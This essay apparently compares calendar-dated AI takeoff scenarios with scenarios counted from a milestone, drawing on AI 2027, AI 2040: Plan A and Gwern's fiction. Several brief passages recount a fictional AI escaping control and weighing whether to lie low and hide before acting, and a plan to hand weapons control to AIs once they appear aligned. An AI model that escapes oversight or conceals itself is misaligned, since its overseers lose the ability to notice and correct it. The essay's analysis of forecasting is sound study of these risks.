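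This world has some politics, but no president or chief executive is a character, no parliament debates anything, and rival governments appear mostly in passing. A treaty called the Taipei Entente requires companies to report large training runs. The researcher stays under the limit because a reported run would require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval, and he has a deadline. A national laboratory has its own carefully controlled AI, which detects the threat and tells its overseers to push the big red button. The managers who read the message don't have the authority to push it, so they run the analysis again, and drones destroy the machine before the analysis is done.

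This is partly because the takeoff is so fast. Nobody can hold an election or pass a law in a week, whichever clock the story uses. A milestone-indexed story about a ten-year takeoff would need to include governments, but its author would have trouble saying much about them. "Fourteen months after the superhuman coder" could fall just before or just after an American election, and the government's behavior might depend on which.

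Gwern's story also moves quickly because of a choice the AI makes. It considers lying low for years or even decades, which would improve its chances if nobody had noticed the escape. It can't be sure that nobody has, so it acts at once. If it had waited, the same starting event could have led to a story lasting decades.

A story can leave out the year and still contain clues to it. Gwern's narrator calls the research methods of the 2020s old-fashioned and mentions that programmers have been auditing the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for over 40 years. Linux came out in 1991, so "20XX" can't be earlier than 2031. A writer who wants the story to fit any year would have to remove such details, which help make the setting convincing.

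### Shocks nobody can date

A dated story tends to include too few disruptions, because nobody can predict which war, market crash or scandal will come in which month. The usual reply, which is also correct, is that inventing a specific shock would make the story less likely to come true.

Suppose a writer can think of ten possible shocks over a two-year story, each with a 10% chance of happening and all independent. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that a war over Taiwan happens and the other nine don't is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%. If the writer also has to pick the right month out of 24, that falls to about 0.16%. A story with no shocks is far more likely than any particular story with them, but there is a 65% chance that it will leave out something important.

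One remedy, which Lifland mentioned to AXRP, is to sample events, choosing them at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. In the example, a writer who sampled would include one shock on average. The story would have a typical number of shocks, but critics could fairly point out that its particular shock would probably never happen.

*AI 2027* has another solution in a footnote. In February 2027, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. According to the footnote, first place goes to whatever crisis is happening at the time, perhaps an arms buildup around Taiwan, a new war in the Middle East or an upheaval at home. This allows for a crisis without guessing which one, but an unnamed crisis can't affect the plot. A real war over Taiwan would take up the president's attention, but it could also cut off most of OpenBrain's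 new chips.

A group can also play out the same situation many times. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise in which 8 to 14 people act out the development of AGI, and the project has run it more than 30 times. Every game includes cyberattacks. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and in a few games the conflict grows into a third world war. The games show how many different stories can follow from one starting point, but how often an event occurs in them is weak evidence of what governments would do, because it reflects what players think of under pressure.

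That starting point is a milestone. The game begins in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the AI's weights, the file of numbers needed to run a copy. The project chose it as the last period in *AI 2027* that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction", since governments would consider extreme moves after that. The exercise uses the dated story to set the scene, and players work out what happens next.

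Milestone-indexed stories can be just as smooth, but they cover less time in which something could go wrong. With Lifland's 3% monthly chance of something very strange, a one-year takeoff has about a 31% chance of containing such an event, compared with about 67% for a three-year story. Strange events before the milestone may change when it arrives, but the story doesn't have to include them.

An author can even count time from the shock itself. Gwern's AI makes a breakthrough that researchers thought would require a model at least a hundred times larger, helped by an unusual training setup and "a bit of luck". Gwern has to make what follows believable, but doesn't have to defend the odds of such a fluke, as someone forecasting a particular year would.

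### AI 2040: a plan with dates

AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group describes adopting the plan as a recommendation and the effects of adopting it as predictions. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and led the new project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

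The team would like governments to adopt something like Plan A soon, because it is unsure how much time remains and expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI in anything from one to ten years. A plan doesn't obviously need dates, but the team chose specific years for a practical reason, that "for purposes of writing a concrete scenario, we need a concrete timeline".

In the scenario, AI becomes a major issue in the 2028 presidential election. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes most of the steps in between in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

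| Step | Date in the scenario | What its timing depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates campaign on how to handle AI | 2028 | The election calendar |
| US and China reach an agreement | 2029 | The election, and how close AI is to superintelligence |
| Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability | Early 2030s | How capable an AI they can keep safe |
| They pause at the level of the best human minds | Mid-2030s | AI capability |
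| AIs take final control of weapons and similar powers | About 2040 | Evidence that the AIs are aligned |
| Superintelligence | 2040 | Mostly the needs of the story |

The election is the only event whose date nobody in the story can choose. The pause would come whenever AIs matched the best people, whether that was 2033 or 2037. Alexander admits that the last step, superintelligence, follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". If the AIs reported that they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he would give them until 2100, so the year in the title is one of the least important dates in the plan.

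The middle dates are also imprecise. Alexander has the world spend about ten years, starting in the mid-2030s, using genius-level AIs to solve alignment. That work would end in the mid-2040s, some years after the handover.

Another clock starts when the countries sign the agreement, and it limits how long they can take. International deals fall apart. Alexander cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which he says lasted barely two years, and the American and Russian arms control treaties, which lasted a few decades. A country could also cheat. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving until people can build a dangerous AI on equipment too small to find. Alexander concludes that the countries should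 get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. If they signed in 2027 instead of 2029, this deadline would also come two years earlier.

The lag from automated AI research to superintelligence also changes while the agreement lasts. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this lag might be anything from a few months to a year, with a lot of uncertainty. He guessed that ten times as much computing power would make research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much about ten times as fast. If the lag is a year when the countries sign, by his figures it falls to about four months once the world has ten times as many chips, and to about five weeks with a hundred times as many. A deal that collapsed after a few years could leave the two countries in a much faster race than the one they had stopped.

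The plan's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the data centers built since the signing, which would return the world to roughly the computing power it had then. This is meant to restore the original lag, but it probably couldn't do so fully, because the plan also makes all AI research public, so everyone would still have the better algorithms.

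Putting dates in the plan makes some problems easier to find. Alexander reports that the technology for monitoring data centers would take one or two years to get ready. The agreement comes in 2029 and superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, so someone has to start building the monitors before the two countries sign. This would be harder to see in a list of conditions such as "agree before AI research is automated."

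Dates also give critics something specific to question. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement noted that the scenario's 2028 candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas, but the scenario leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies. The commenter thought that promise would outdo all the others in a campaign.

If the superhuman AI researcher comes in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, the 2028 election becomes a problem for the scenario, because the limits and the pause could move earlier but the election can't. Kokotajlo had already told Lawfare that he might regret having almost nothing important happen before the deal with China. He now thought serious domestic regulation was a more realistic first step and would make the deal easier to reach. Such regulation would also not have to wait for a new president.

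### Using both clocks

The *AI 2027* team combines the two clocks by keeping its dated story and updating a separate forecast of the arrival date. In November, Lifland and colleagues described how far their views had moved and linked to a saved copy of the AI Futures Model containing Kokotajlo's August forecast. Readers can compare the old forecast with the new one, which they can't do when an author overwrites the old one.

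Readers can also change the model's inputs and see how the dates change. This is useful for the assumptions that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges people strongly disagree about. But the model produces a set of curves, and readers still have to imagine what a government would do at each point.

A third format is a set of stories with different arrival years. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his team deliberately varied the year in which superintelligence arrives by default across scenarios, because they were uncertain when it would. After using 2027, they moved to 2030, which was Larsen's median but later than Kokotajlo himself expected. The two stories also differ in purpose, so a reader who compares them can't easily separate the effect of three more years from the effect of wiser governments.

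A set of scenarios can include a future in which the milestone never comes. In the "Plateau" story in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, AI settles into useful but narrow applications and never becomes AGI. A milestone-indexed story cannot describe this world, because there is no milestone to count from. Sets of stories usually don't give a probability for each one, so readers may assume that five stories are equally likely even when their authors don't believe that.

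A scenario can also switch partway through from calendar dates to time since a milestone. A workshop worksheet, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, asks people to describe how AGI arrives "in year X" and what happens afterward. They spend 35 minutes on the run-up, which includes choosing X, and 40 on the consequences, which include how long superintelligence takes to follow. Each person records the arrival date and the lag to superintelligence separately, so an organizer could compare the lags of people who disagreed by decades about X.

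Authors can also give a range for the lag. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines a "superhuman gap", which starts when AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs and ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under one year, 50% that it is under four and 75% that it is under ten. He gives no arrival date for either milestone. A takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027* would fall in the fastest quarter of his own forecast, but a single story can't show where it falls in a range of outcomes, whichever clock it uses.

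### One event, three ways

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap AI that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers. Suppose a state unemployment office reads this in December 2026 and wants to finish a year-long rebuild of its claims system before anything similar happens. The table describes the event in three ways, the last of which includes an invented forecast for the superhuman coder (SC).

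| Form | The event | What the office can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | In July 2027, the leading company releases a cheap AI that can do most remote work. | It has seven months, so a full rebuild will be too late. |
| Counted from SC | Four months after SC, the company releases the AI. | It can't wait for SC, because it would finish eight months late. |
| Counted from SC, with a forecast | The release comes four months after SC. The chance of SC is 25% by August 2027, 50% by August 2028 and 75% by August 2030. | If it starts now, it has a 25% chance of being too late. If it waits a year, the chance is 50%. |

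The dated form is the easiest both to act on and to misuse. An office that took July 2027 as certain might settle for a rushed repair it could finish in seven months. If the release then came in 2029, it would have had time for the full rebuild. An office that thought the date absurd might do nothing.

The second form gives the office no reason to start this year instead of in ten years, but it does rule out waiting to start until AI companies have automated coding. In the story, anyone outside OpenBrain gets even less than four months' warning, because the company keeps Agent-3 secret and the public learns how far it has come only when Agent-3-mini appears. OpenBrain's staff could make better use of this form, since they can see the milestone coming.

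With the third form, the office can compare costs. Waiting a year adds 25 percentage points to the risk of being late. If being late would cost the state $100 million, that adds $25 million in expected losses, so waiting makes sense only if it saves more than that. The office can decide to start now without believing that the release will come in 2027, or even that it will probably come before 2029.

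The four-month lag is also uncertain. In the story, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini after its rivals have released their own AIs and pushed for rules to slow OpenBrain down. With less pressure, it might have waited. If the lag were eight months instead of four, the forecast's 50% date would move from December 2028 to April 2029, a small change compared with the three years between its 25% and 75% dates. For superintelligence, Alexander's 25% and 75% points for the gap are nine years apart, so the office would need a forecast of the lag at least as much as a forecast of the arrival date.
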